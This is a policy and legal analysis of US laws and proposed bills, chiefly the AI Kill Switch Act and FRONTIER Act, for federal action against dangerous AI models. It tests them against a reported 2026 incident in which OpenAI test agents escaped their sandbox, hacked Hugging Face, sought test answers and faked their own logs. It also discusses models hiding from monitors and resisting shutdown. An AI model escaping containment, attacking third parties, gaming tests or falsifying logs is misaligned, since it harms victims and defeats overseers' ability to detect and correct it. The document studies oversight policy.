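Congress could supply the missing standard by specifying which AI failures or harms justify federal action. Under such an incident trigger, the government could use a power once a model had, for example, resisted a shutdown or caused a certain number of deaths. None of the older statutes works this way, so officials who want to stop a dangerous model must present the problem as a foreign threat, an export or an overdue military order.

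Those labels bring limits that have little to do with the danger. The June letter to Anthropic could restrict only foreign users, although a cyberweapon is just as dangerous in American hands. The sponsors of one such bill complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). A law about AI failures could drop the requirement of a foreign connection.

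A company can also prepare for a failure that the law names. A developer can build a monitor that detects a model tampering with its own shutdown controls, but it can't prepare in the same way for a finding that an order would "promote the national defense". If the government acts, a judge can compare the facts with the failures listed in the law.

Congress can also match the powers to the event. Section 3816 lets officials order goods, but when a model escapes, they need to stop it from running, cut off its users and preserve its weights as evidence. A new statute can grant each of those powers by name.

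### Companies and models the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill with an incident trigger on July 23, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give new powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. It sets one test for the AI system and another for the company:

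- Developing the system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power, at US cloud prices.
- The company must operate the system, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue.

The revenue test could exclude the newest models. A model released in January 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so the bill might not apply to it until 2028. The government could argue that the $500 million threshold applies to the combined revenue of a company's qualifying systems, but the text doesn't clearly say so. A well-funded developer that sells very little would fall outside the bill on either reading.

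The Secretary could fix these problems by rule, because the bill requires the department to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the department would also decide which incidents count. The bill's text doesn't give the department that power, so only Congress could change the list of incidents.

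### The four kinds of covered incident

The Secretary may issue an emergency order after any of four events, which the bill calls covered incidents:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
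- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill gives four examples of lost control. The system might disobey instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, change its own safety restrictions, subvert a monitor, or get access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second kind of incident requires harm. If a model copied its own weights to an outside server, the Secretary could act before it had hurt anyone. The definition of the first kind doesn't specify who must commit the sabotage, so it might also cover an employee who blocked a lawful shutdown.

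The list deals less well with misuse. If a model helps a user design a pathogen as asked, without hiding anything or resisting anyone, the Secretary might have to wait for ten deaths and then show that the model caused them, even though a person carried out the attack. The government could argue that the model was pursuing a goal its developer never intended, but all four examples of lost control describe a system acting against the people in charge of it. Lieu's office says the bill would deal with models that have "insufficient guardrails", which was the government's complaint about Fable 5, but the bill's text only weakly supports that reading.

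### From the Secretary's finding to the penalties

An emergency order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then determines that a covered incident has occurred. Neither of them can veto the order, whereas banking law makes some takeovers depend on several officials' approval.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This can mean suspending certain accounts, ending all access or shutting the system down.
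3. The company must preserve the weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has carried out the order.
4. The department checks the company's confirmation through an audit, an on-site inspection or similar means. The Secretary also reports the incident and the order to Congress.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force. The Secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal.
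6. The company has 60 days from the order to seek review in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

The inspection step lets officials confirm that a model has really stopped running. The bill also lets the department subpoena documents and testimony.

A company that violates the emergency provisions faces a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, and the maximum for other violations is $2 million a day. A company that barely met the revenue test would be earning about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher penalty would soon ruin it, though a much larger developer could pay for longer. The department must give notice and offer a hearing before it imposes either penalty, so the penalties are too slow for a crisis that lasts hours. The department could move faster by asking the Attorney General to seek a court order.

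The bill gives the Secretary only the power to direct a company. If a company tried to obey but could not stop its model, the Secretary would have no authority to take over the data center.

### Orders before an incident

The order clause applies only once an incident "has occurred," so the Secretary could not order a company to act on a warning, even though other parts of the bill provide for early action. In its rules on shutdown capability, the department would have to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a system down or disabling one of its capabilities, for use when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. Companies would also have to be able to suspend accounts that the Secretary had identified as risky.

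The department might try to close this gap with a rule requiring companies to slow a system down whenever a credible risk appears. A company could object that the bill authorizes rules about maintaining a capability and reporting incidents, but not rules about when to use that capability.

Even the bill's supporters describe its trigger in different ways. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in the sponsors' announcement that the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI came closer to the bill's text, saying there that the government could order a shutdown "when a serious incident occurs".

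Congress could adopt Carson's version with a few extra words. The bill already lets the department refer a case to the Attorney General when it believes a violation by a company has occurred, "is occurring, or is about to occur". Adding the same phrase to the order clause would let the Secretary stop a model that was about to cause an incident.

Without that change, an order could come too late. A company has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and an escaped model could spread widely in that time. The Secretary can act before the report arrives, but may have no other way to learn of the incident. Supporters can fairly reply that the bill would still save time, because companies would have to build a working off switch in advance. They can also point to the three kinds of incident that qualify without any harm.

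### Failures during tests

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". In red-teaming, testers attack a system or tempt it to misbehave to find its weaknesses. Without the exclusion, the government could shut down a product because its model tried to disable its monitor in such a test. Developers would then have a strong reason to run easier tests, which would provide fewer early warnings.

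The bill is less clear about a model that breaks out of the test. It defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", so the government could argue that the exclusion ends when the model leaves that environment. The company could reply that the incident began in a structured test and remained part of it. The text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, about a week before OpenAI disclosed that a model under test had hacked another company, which may explain why the bill doesn't address the question.

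The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others. A developer's most capable model may spend months in internal use before release, and during that time the Secretary probably could not order the developer to stop it.

### The FRONTIER Act's risk trigger

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a different trigger in July. Under section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if nothing had gone wrong. The power covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

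A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of three things: help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model evading control. The first covers a model that follows instructions to help design a pathogen.

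| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary |
| Trigger | A covered incident "has occurred" | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Models in internal use only | Probably outside the bill | Inside the bill |
| Time limit on an order | None stated | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable on a new finding |
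| Review by the department | Petition within 48 hours, decision within five days | Hearing request within 10 days, decision within 30 days |
| Review by a court | Available at once | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims |
| Largest civil penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

In a fast crisis, the FRONTIER Act allows a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The Secretary must normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too imminent. The department would have to show at a later hearing that adequate evidence supported the order. Anyone who willfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

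Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would rule out the Defense Production Act and export-control letters in the gravest cases but leave them available in lesser ones. An official who wanted to avoid the hearing and the deadlines would therefore have a reason to play down the danger. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, the Homeland Security Secretary might lose the power to shut down the most dangerous models. Another law could authorize such an order only if it expressly mentioned section 8, and the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't.

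Dario Amodei's June proposal also based its trigger on risk, but it required a third-party assessment as part of that trigger. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed assessors, who would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. But the Secretary could ignore the alert or act without one. Amodei's version would make it harder to shut down a model for political reasons, but a slow or mistaken assessor could delay an urgent order.

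### The choice between harm and risk

Officials can prove harm that has already happened with records of deaths and damage, which the company and a judge can examine, though adding up $100 million in losses might take weeks. A prediction that a model could kill 50 people is harder to prove because it depends on test results that people can interpret differently, as Anthropic and the government did in June.

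A risk trigger is therefore close to a standing power and similarly open to abuse. To limit abuse, the FRONTIER Act sets a high threshold and short deadlines, and requires written reasons. A pure harm trigger is harder to abuse, but the government can't use it until some of the people it is meant to protect have died.

Most of the AI Kill Switch Act's list falls between these two. Investigators can verify that a model disabled its monitor, and that is a warning even if no one has been hurt. Using such conduct as a trigger seems to be the bill's best idea. But it cannot cover a model that has never disobeyed anyone and would help a terrorist who asked, because the only evidence against that model is a forecast.

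Congress could write an AI statute that covers both incidents and the risk of them, as the Dodd-Frank Act's trigger covers both a financial company's default and the danger of one. The statute could allow brief, reversible restrictions when there is a credible risk of an incident, but require an actual incident for a longer shutdown.

### Vague terms

The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario could cover many ordinary software errors. A coding assistant that deletes the wrong folder, for example, has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. The definition doesn't require any risk, although Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, described the scenario as a risky action that the developer did not intend. The bill's four examples don't narrow the definition, because the bill introduces them with "including".

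"Concealment" and "intention" would also be hard to prove. To show that a model concealed a capability, the department would have to rule out that the monitor missed it. If courts accepted weak evidence of either, a Secretary who disliked a company could probably find a covered incident in any widely used product.

The sponsors don't directly answer this objection in their published case, but they say a graduated response would make the government's tools "match the severity of the incident". A deleted folder would hardly justify a shutdown, and a company could argue that in court, but the order stays in force while the court considers it.

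The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control". *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the Canary Institute's blog, reads the phrase as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, and urges the sponsors to confirm this. The vagueness matters less in this Act because losing control of a model only obliges the developer to file a report within 72 hours. The Secretary must still find an imminent catastrophic risk before issuing an order.

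### Evidence in the company's hands

The developer usually has the records that would show whether an incident has happened. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the developer's 15-day reporting period begins only when it "becomes aware" of the incident, so a company that monitors its models carelessly may never have to report. Even a careful company may not know about an incident if its model has hidden something from the monitors.

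The bill's subpoena power is a partial answer, since the department could investigate after a tip from an employee or a victim. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the FRONTIER Act for lacking this power, which leaves officials with only what the developer volunteers. It contrasts this with aviation, where one body collects confidential reports and another investigates crashes and can subpoena evidence. The criticism is fair for smaller developers but too strong for the largest, because the act lets Commerce order extra assessments of them and see the assessors' supporting material.

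Commerce would also need staff who could understand the evidence. The same commentary points out that the bill provides no money for the new Under Secretary who would advise on emergency orders. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists that official's other duties, including licensing the assessors and reviewing all incident reports.

Reporting duties can also make escapes harder to detect. A developer that wants fewer reports can train its models not to escape, but the Canary commentary warns that this training may instead teach them to escape only when no one is watching. An incident trigger would then become less reliable as models got better at hiding their escapes.

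### Progress in Congress

None of these proposals appears to have passed either house by December 5, 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If it doesn't, he will be better placed to push a new version in January, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18. He is also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

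The final wording of section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, may differ from the July text. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought a September committee vote and new language on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19, but the full text is not yet out.

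Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked Senate leaders in September for a vote on the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938. The bill would create a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The senators argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". With such a program, officials could base a risk trigger on evidence that did not come from the developer.

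Three other senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. They were the majority leader, John Thune, the Commerce Committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in mid-September that they had published no text and had not agreed on how much power to give the government.

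Any of these bills would probably need President Trump's signature. In September he dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation with regulation.

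## Whether each trigger would be met in a peacetime AI crisis

Until Congress passes one of these bills, officials in an AI crisis can use only the older statutes. Some of those statutes' triggers would not be met, and others would be met but would authorize the wrong steps. If a power becomes available only a week after a model escapes, there may be little left for officials to control. In July 2026, models being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and the dates of that incident show how soon each trigger could have been met.

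### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, and the other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from attacking computers, and confined the two models to an environment with no direct internet access. The models worked as many separate agents. Some escaped this environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

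OpenAI gave these dates in a technical report that it published on August 26:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to the agents but let the test continue |
| July 5 | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and shut the service down; testing resumed two days later |
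| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| July 19 | A new alert drew OpenAI's attention to agents inside its own network |
| July 20 | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and began containment |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |
| July 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype |

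Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. By then, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Outside investigators found that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that agents faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local.

Accounts of the discovery differ. People who spoke to Reuters said that Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI when OpenAI got in touch, and that the two companies first communicated on July 20 (Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*). According to OpenAI's report, it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 to ask, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. On either account, a week passed between the end of the intrusion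 and the day the companies compared their evidence. OpenAI has since conceded that some of the earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

### The government's response

By July 23 the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to a White House official cited in *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (Rozen, 2026). On July 31 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing. They were concerned that the company had apparently failed to detect the attack in real time (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

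State officials went further. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). California's attorney general also opened an investigation.

No federal agency appears to have ordered OpenAI to do anything. Less than six weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had restricted two Anthropic models over a capability that had not yet hurt anyone. The difference shows how much depends on whether an official wants to act. On September 14 President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Boak (2026), in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). A president who believes that may not use a power even when its trigger is clearly met, so the comparison below covers only what the law would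 allow.

### Four cases and six kinds of trigger

The July incident is only one form that a domestic crisis could take. The table compares it with three hypothetical cases:

- Testers find a dangerous capability in a released model. Nobody has come to harm, and the maker declines to withdraw the model.
- A model's weights are running on machines outside its maker's control. The maker cooperates, but the government needs to direct cloud providers.
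- A company refuses to stop a training run that officials judge dangerous.

"Not met" means officials cannot use the power because its legal condition is not satisfied. If the condition is satisfied but the power falls short of what officials need, the entry describes the limit. The last two rows cover bills that Congress has not passed.

| Trigger | Who decides, and how fast | July incident | Dangerous released model | Escaped weights | Disputed training run |
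|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War (section 4882) | President; at once if a war exists | Not met by the incident itself | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Declared emergency (International Emergency Economic Powers Act) | President; within a day | Not met: no threat from abroad | Arguably met; reaches foreign users only | Arguably met if copies run abroad; does not reach purely American dealings | Not met: no threat from abroad |
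| Refusal (section 3816) | President; after the company misses a deadline, with a sixty-day wait for large orders | Not met: no order to refuse | Not met: the company refused a request, not an order for goods | Not met: the maker is cooperating | Not met: the company refused to stop, not to supply |
| Standing power (Defense Production Act, export-control letters) | President or a department head; same day | Met; little left to order | Met; a letter reaches foreign users only, and the Act is untested | Met; reaches American cloud providers, perhaps not far enough | Met; power to stop training is untested |
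| Incident (AI Kill Switch Act) | Homeland Security Secretary; possibly same day | Disputed; does not reach the prototype | Not met | Met if the model took its own weights; does not reach most cloud providers | Not met, and the model is outside the bill |
| Risk (FRONTIER Act, section 8) | Commerce Secretary; quickly, by provisional order | Probably not met | Met if the risk is imminent | Met if the risk is imminent; seems to reach developers only | Met if the risk is imminent; reaches training |

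### The July incident under existing law

The war trigger would not have been met in peacetime. But fighting with Iran resumed that month, so the President could have argued that the country was at war. Section 4882 would then have let him order products from OpenAI, but not make it end a test.

Trump could have declared a national emergency the day OpenAI disclosed its role. But the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would not have applied, because the threat began inside an American company. The declaration would have let him use the radio provision of the Communications Act, which does not cover the computers that ran the agents. The refusal trigger would not have been met either, because OpenAI had received no order to refuse and began stopping the tests itself.

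The Defense Production Act was in force that month, and its trigger was probably met. Hugging Face may not count as critical infrastructure, but agents that can take over a company's servers are a plausible threat to systems that do. By July 21, though, a priority order would have achieved little, and the information power in section 4555 would have been more useful. The House subcommittee asked for a briefing, but section 4555 would have let officials demand the agents' records, take sworn testimony and inspect OpenAI's premises.

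The government could not have used any of these powers against OpenAI before July 20, when the company found the link, unless OpenAI had reported the earlier warnings. The attack was over by then, but an order might still have sped up the clean-up. OpenAI took until July 25 to stop all work with the prototype, and on July 29 it shut down another saved version from the same family of models. An independent inspection might have found that version sooner.

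### Two readings of the Kill Switch Act's testing exclusion

If the AI Kill Switch Act had been law, the Secretary of Homeland Security would first have needed to determine that a covered incident had occurred. No deaths occurred and nobody has reported $100 million in damage, but the facts fit two of the bill's other categories. The agents pursued a goal that OpenAI had not intended, and the faked logs look like concealment from a monitor. But the bill counts only events that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

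TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) concluded that the OpenAI incident might not qualify for a shutdown order. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* said the law would not cover it at all.

The bill's wording gives this view good support. The U.S. House text defines red-teaming as structured testing that meets three requirements, one of which is a controlled environment. The bill also excludes "other" structured testing, which presumably means testing that doesn't meet all three. OpenAI could therefore argue that its test was still structured testing after the agents escaped, because they were still working on the tasks it had set them.

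A government lawyer would first argue that the harm occurred on Hugging Face's servers, which nobody was testing, and that Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. The exclusion lets developers tempt a model to misbehave without risking a shutdown, and that purpose does not extend to attacks on third parties. The sponsors also cited the breach when they announced the bill, but this gives the argument limited support. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026), the bill's draft predates Hugging Face's disclosure of the intrusion, so the drafters could hardly have chosen their words with it in mind.

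OpenAI's reading seems closer to the grammar, and the government's seems closer to the purpose. In a crisis, the government's reading would probably prevail at first, because an order stays in force while the company challenges it. But a Secretary who doubted the legal basis might hesitate to sign an order, and a delay of even a few days would matter.

The exclusion would not cover every breakout. According to OpenAI's report, an agent had already tried to get onto the internet on May 8, during a training run, which is hard to describe as structured testing.

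Even on the government's reading, the bill would not have covered the prototype that did most of the damage, because the prototype was for internal use and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but the Secretary would have had to show that it earned $500 million in 2025 or persuade a court to count revenue from OpenAI's other models. Broader wording on tests would not solve this problem.

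Representative Moran, the bill's Republican sponsor, had already used narrower wording in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a draft dated June 23. That draft requires developers to report attempts to evade human control. It excludes such behavior only if an evaluation designed to elicit it was its sole cause, the model is not in production use, and the behavior does not indicate how the model would behave in production. The July incident would very likely have been reportable, because OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking inside a sealed environment and describes the escape as unintended. Copying this exclusion into the AI Kill Switch Act would settle most of the argument.

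The FRONTIER Act covers internal models, so the Commerce Secretary would have had power over the prototype. But the Secretary would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and these agents were trying to cheat on a test and did limited damage. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Even that danger would be hard to call imminent if it was six months away.

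### A dangerous model that its maker will not withdraw

The June dispute over Fable 5 came close to this case. The Commerce Department needed only a finding of risk to send its letter, but the letter covered only foreign users. A company determined to keep selling its model could therefore obey such a letter and keep serving Americans.

A declared emergency has the same limit. The President could use it to cut off foreign groups planning attacks with the model, but not to withdraw the model from everyone else.

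The maker's public, written refusal wouldn't meet any legal condition either. Section 3816 covers refusals to supply military goods, and this company would probably be glad to sell the armed forces as much access as they wanted.

The AI Kill Switch Act's trigger would also not be met, because a capability alone does not count as an incident. The Secretary would have to wait until the model resisted its operators, hid something or caused mass harm. The FRONTIER Act suits this case much better, since its trigger is the risk itself. The dispute would be over whether the risk was "imminent", because a test result shows what a model can do, and officials might have no evidence that anyone was about to use it.

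None of these powers would be much use if the company had published the model's weights. An order could stop it from distributing more copies, but copies already downloaded would keep working.

### Weights running on other companies' machines

When weights escape, cloud providers matter more than the model's maker. Officials need them to search their machines, isolate the model and perhaps cut off paying customers. The July incident suggests how quickly the number of companies involved can grow. The weights had not escaped, but OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a July 28 update that agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the attack. OpenAI had to notify the owners of those services separately.

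Most providers would want to help, so a trigger that requires refusal would work worst here. If a provider asked for proof before disconnecting a hospital's account, a court might not count the delay as a refusal. Providers might also fear lawsuits from customers they cut off by mistake, so they would need the government to protect them from liability.

The Defense Production Act's trigger would be met the same day. The Act applies to any American company that can do the work, and it protects companies from liability for obeying an order. Officials could use it to give priority to a contract for finding and isolating the model. Their power to order a provider to switch off a customer is less certain, because such an order looks more like a prohibition than a contract. The Act would do nothing about servers abroad, and Congress has extended its main powers only until December 11.

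The wire provision of the Communications Act might let the President disconnect a data center from the internet, which is close to what officials would want. But the President couldn't use it in peacetime because of its war trigger.

The AI bills do surprisingly badly in this case. The AI Kill Switch Act lists a model gaining access to its own weights without permission as an example of lost control, so a model that copied itself would quickly meet the trigger. If a thief had taken the weights, none of the Act's four kinds of incident would clearly apply until the stolen model did something. Either way, the Secretary could give orders only to companies that sell the system on a large scale, which might include a cloud provider that resells the model but not one that is unknowingly hosting an escaped copy.

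The FRONTIER Act's emergency power also seems to cover only developers. *Congress moves at tech pace* expects the government's cybersecurity agency and the FBI to handle much of the response to a rogue model, and notes that the bill doesn't explain how they would coordinate with Commerce. A bigger problem is that ordering a cloud provider to isolate an escaped model would probably count as restricting the model, and in the gravest cases only section 8 would allow that. If so, the President could not use the Defense Production Act to give the order, even though that Act covers cloud providers. Congress could fix this by exempting orders to companies that did not develop the model.

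### A training run that the company refuses to stop

OpenAI stopped training its prototype voluntarily. If a company refused to do the same, most of the triggers would not be met, because they depend on events that would not have happened yet. A model in training has no users and may have harmed nobody. Nothing connects it to a foreign country, and there is no war or overdue military order.

The AI Kill Switch Act's trigger would not be met here, for two independent reasons. No incident has occurred, and the bill doesn't cover a model that the company has not offered to anyone.

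The Defense Production Act's trigger would be met if the President judged an order appropriate to national defense, but nobody has tested whether he could use the Act to forbid training. If the developer rented its computers, the government might be able to stop a training run indirectly by placing a priority order with the cloud provider for the capacity the run was using. The provider sells computing time, so it could not easily object that the government had ordered something it doesn't supply. This route also avoids section 3816, which covers only goods and requires a wait for large orders. It would work less well against a developer that owned its data centers and didn't rent them out.

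A court might conclude that such an order was a pretext if the government had no use for the computing power. Officials would have a stronger case if they actually needed it, for example to test other models for the same danger.

The FRONTIER Act is the only one of these laws and bills that plainly lets an official suspend the development of a model, but its trigger would be hard to meet. Evidence about an unfinished model is thin, and the developer holds nearly all of it. The company could also argue that an unfinished model it might never release posed no imminent risk. If the company defied the order, it would face fines and its executives might face prison, but the bill would not let the government take over the data center.

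### How the government would learn of the event

Officials cannot make a finding about an event they haven't heard of. In July, they probably heard first from the victim, Hugging Face. People who spoke to Reuters said Hugging Face had gone to the FBI before OpenAI contacted it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a company spokesperson told Bloomberg OpenAI had also communicated with law enforcement. If the agents had broken into a company with weaker defenses, weeks might have passed before anyone outside OpenAI knew.

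The AI Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report critical safety incidents. It also requires a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours (Counsel Stack reproduces the text). The federal bill has no such rule, so a company could wait two weeks to report a model that was attacking hospitals and still comply with the bill.

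Other lawmakers have chosen shorter reporting deadlines. The FRONTIER Act and New York's RAISE Act allow 72 hours. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union's code of practice allows five days for serious cybersecurity breaches and two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act allows seven days, or less if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

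The length of the deadline matters less than when it starts. The table applies three of the deadlines to the dates in OpenAI's report, assuming that each law covered the event:

| What OpenAI knew | 72 hours (FRONTIER Act) | 7 days (AI Incident Reporting Act) | 15 days (AI Kill Switch Act, SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26: agents had reached the internet | May 29 | June 2 | June 10 |
| June 27: monitoring alert | June 30 | July 4 | July 12 |
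| July 5: agents had controlled an internal service | July 8 | July 12 | July 20 |
| July 20: agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | July 23 | July 27 | August 4 |

If the period began on July 20, all these deadlines would fall after OpenAI had told the public. If it began with the alert of June 27, officials would have received a report at least a week before the intrusion under a 72-hour or seven-day deadline. Under a 15-day deadline, the report would have been due during the attack.

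A company would argue that the reporting period started on the latest possible date. OpenAI's on-call staff knew in June that agents were misusing an internal service, but according to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what this meant. It is unclear whether a company "becomes aware" of an incident when an engineer sees it or when an executive understands it. Moran's bill starts the period when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened, which makes it somewhat harder for a company to argue that the period had not started because staff had not told executives.

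No law appears to have required OpenAI to report the hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in California's emergency services office, told a hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to subvert controls, outside an evaluation designed to produce that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

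KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena are more cautious, and the law's text seems to support them, because OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking rather than deception. They think the catastrophic-risk condition was the hardest to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. They also object that a report is supposed to start an investigation, but a company often cannot know whether these conditions hold until someone has investigated. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

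A state report might not reach the federal officials who hold these powers. SB 53 lets California pass reports to the federal government but does not require it to. A report also needs to contain little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. That could alert an official to a problem, but it would seldom justify a shutdown order by itself. The official would need a power to demand more information, such as section 4555 or the subpoenas in the AI Kill Switch Act.

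Companies may report more if they don't expect to be punished for it. Moran's bill bars the government from using a developer's report to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action against it. The bill still lets agencies use the information to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, so a report could probably support an emergency order.

Of the other three cases, outsiders can test a released model, and cloud providers may notice an escaped one. A dangerous training run is the hardest to discover, because the evidence stays inside the company. SB 53 requires large developers to send California confidential summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act would require outside assessors to alert Commerce, but only about five companies would have to hire them. Employees might also speak up, although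 *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill doesn't protect whistleblowers.

A reporting deadline does not help if the developer has not noticed the event. OpenAI's report concludes that the company's monitoring for commercial products would have flagged the agents' behavior as unsafe, but OpenAI was not running it on these tests. A law could require developers to keep such monitors on during internal tests, even when they turn other safeguards off.

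## Whether courts hold presidents to statutory triggers

A narrow trigger restrains a president only if someone enforces it. Truman lost the steel case after his lawyers had admitted that he had not met the conditions of either seizure statute. A president in an AI crisis would probably claim to have met the statute's conditions, perhaps by saying that war was imminent or that the threat came from abroad. A company that disagreed would have to persuade a judge to reject the claim.

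American judges have disagreed for two centuries about how closely to check a president's claim that a statutory trigger has been met. They have had to review such claims repeatedly since March 2025, because President Trump has used old emergency statutes for new purposes, such as setting tariffs, removing alleged gang members and keeping a coal plant open.

### Older cases on emergencies and wars

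Congress imposed rent control on Washington in 1919, after the First World War had filled the city with government workers, and later extended it. In August 1922 the city's rent commission set new rents for the Chastleton, an apartment building, and backdated them to March. The owners sued, arguing that the emergency was over. The local appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit. It recalled in *Peck v. Fink* (1924) that it had left the Supreme Court to decide whether conditions had changed enough to matter.

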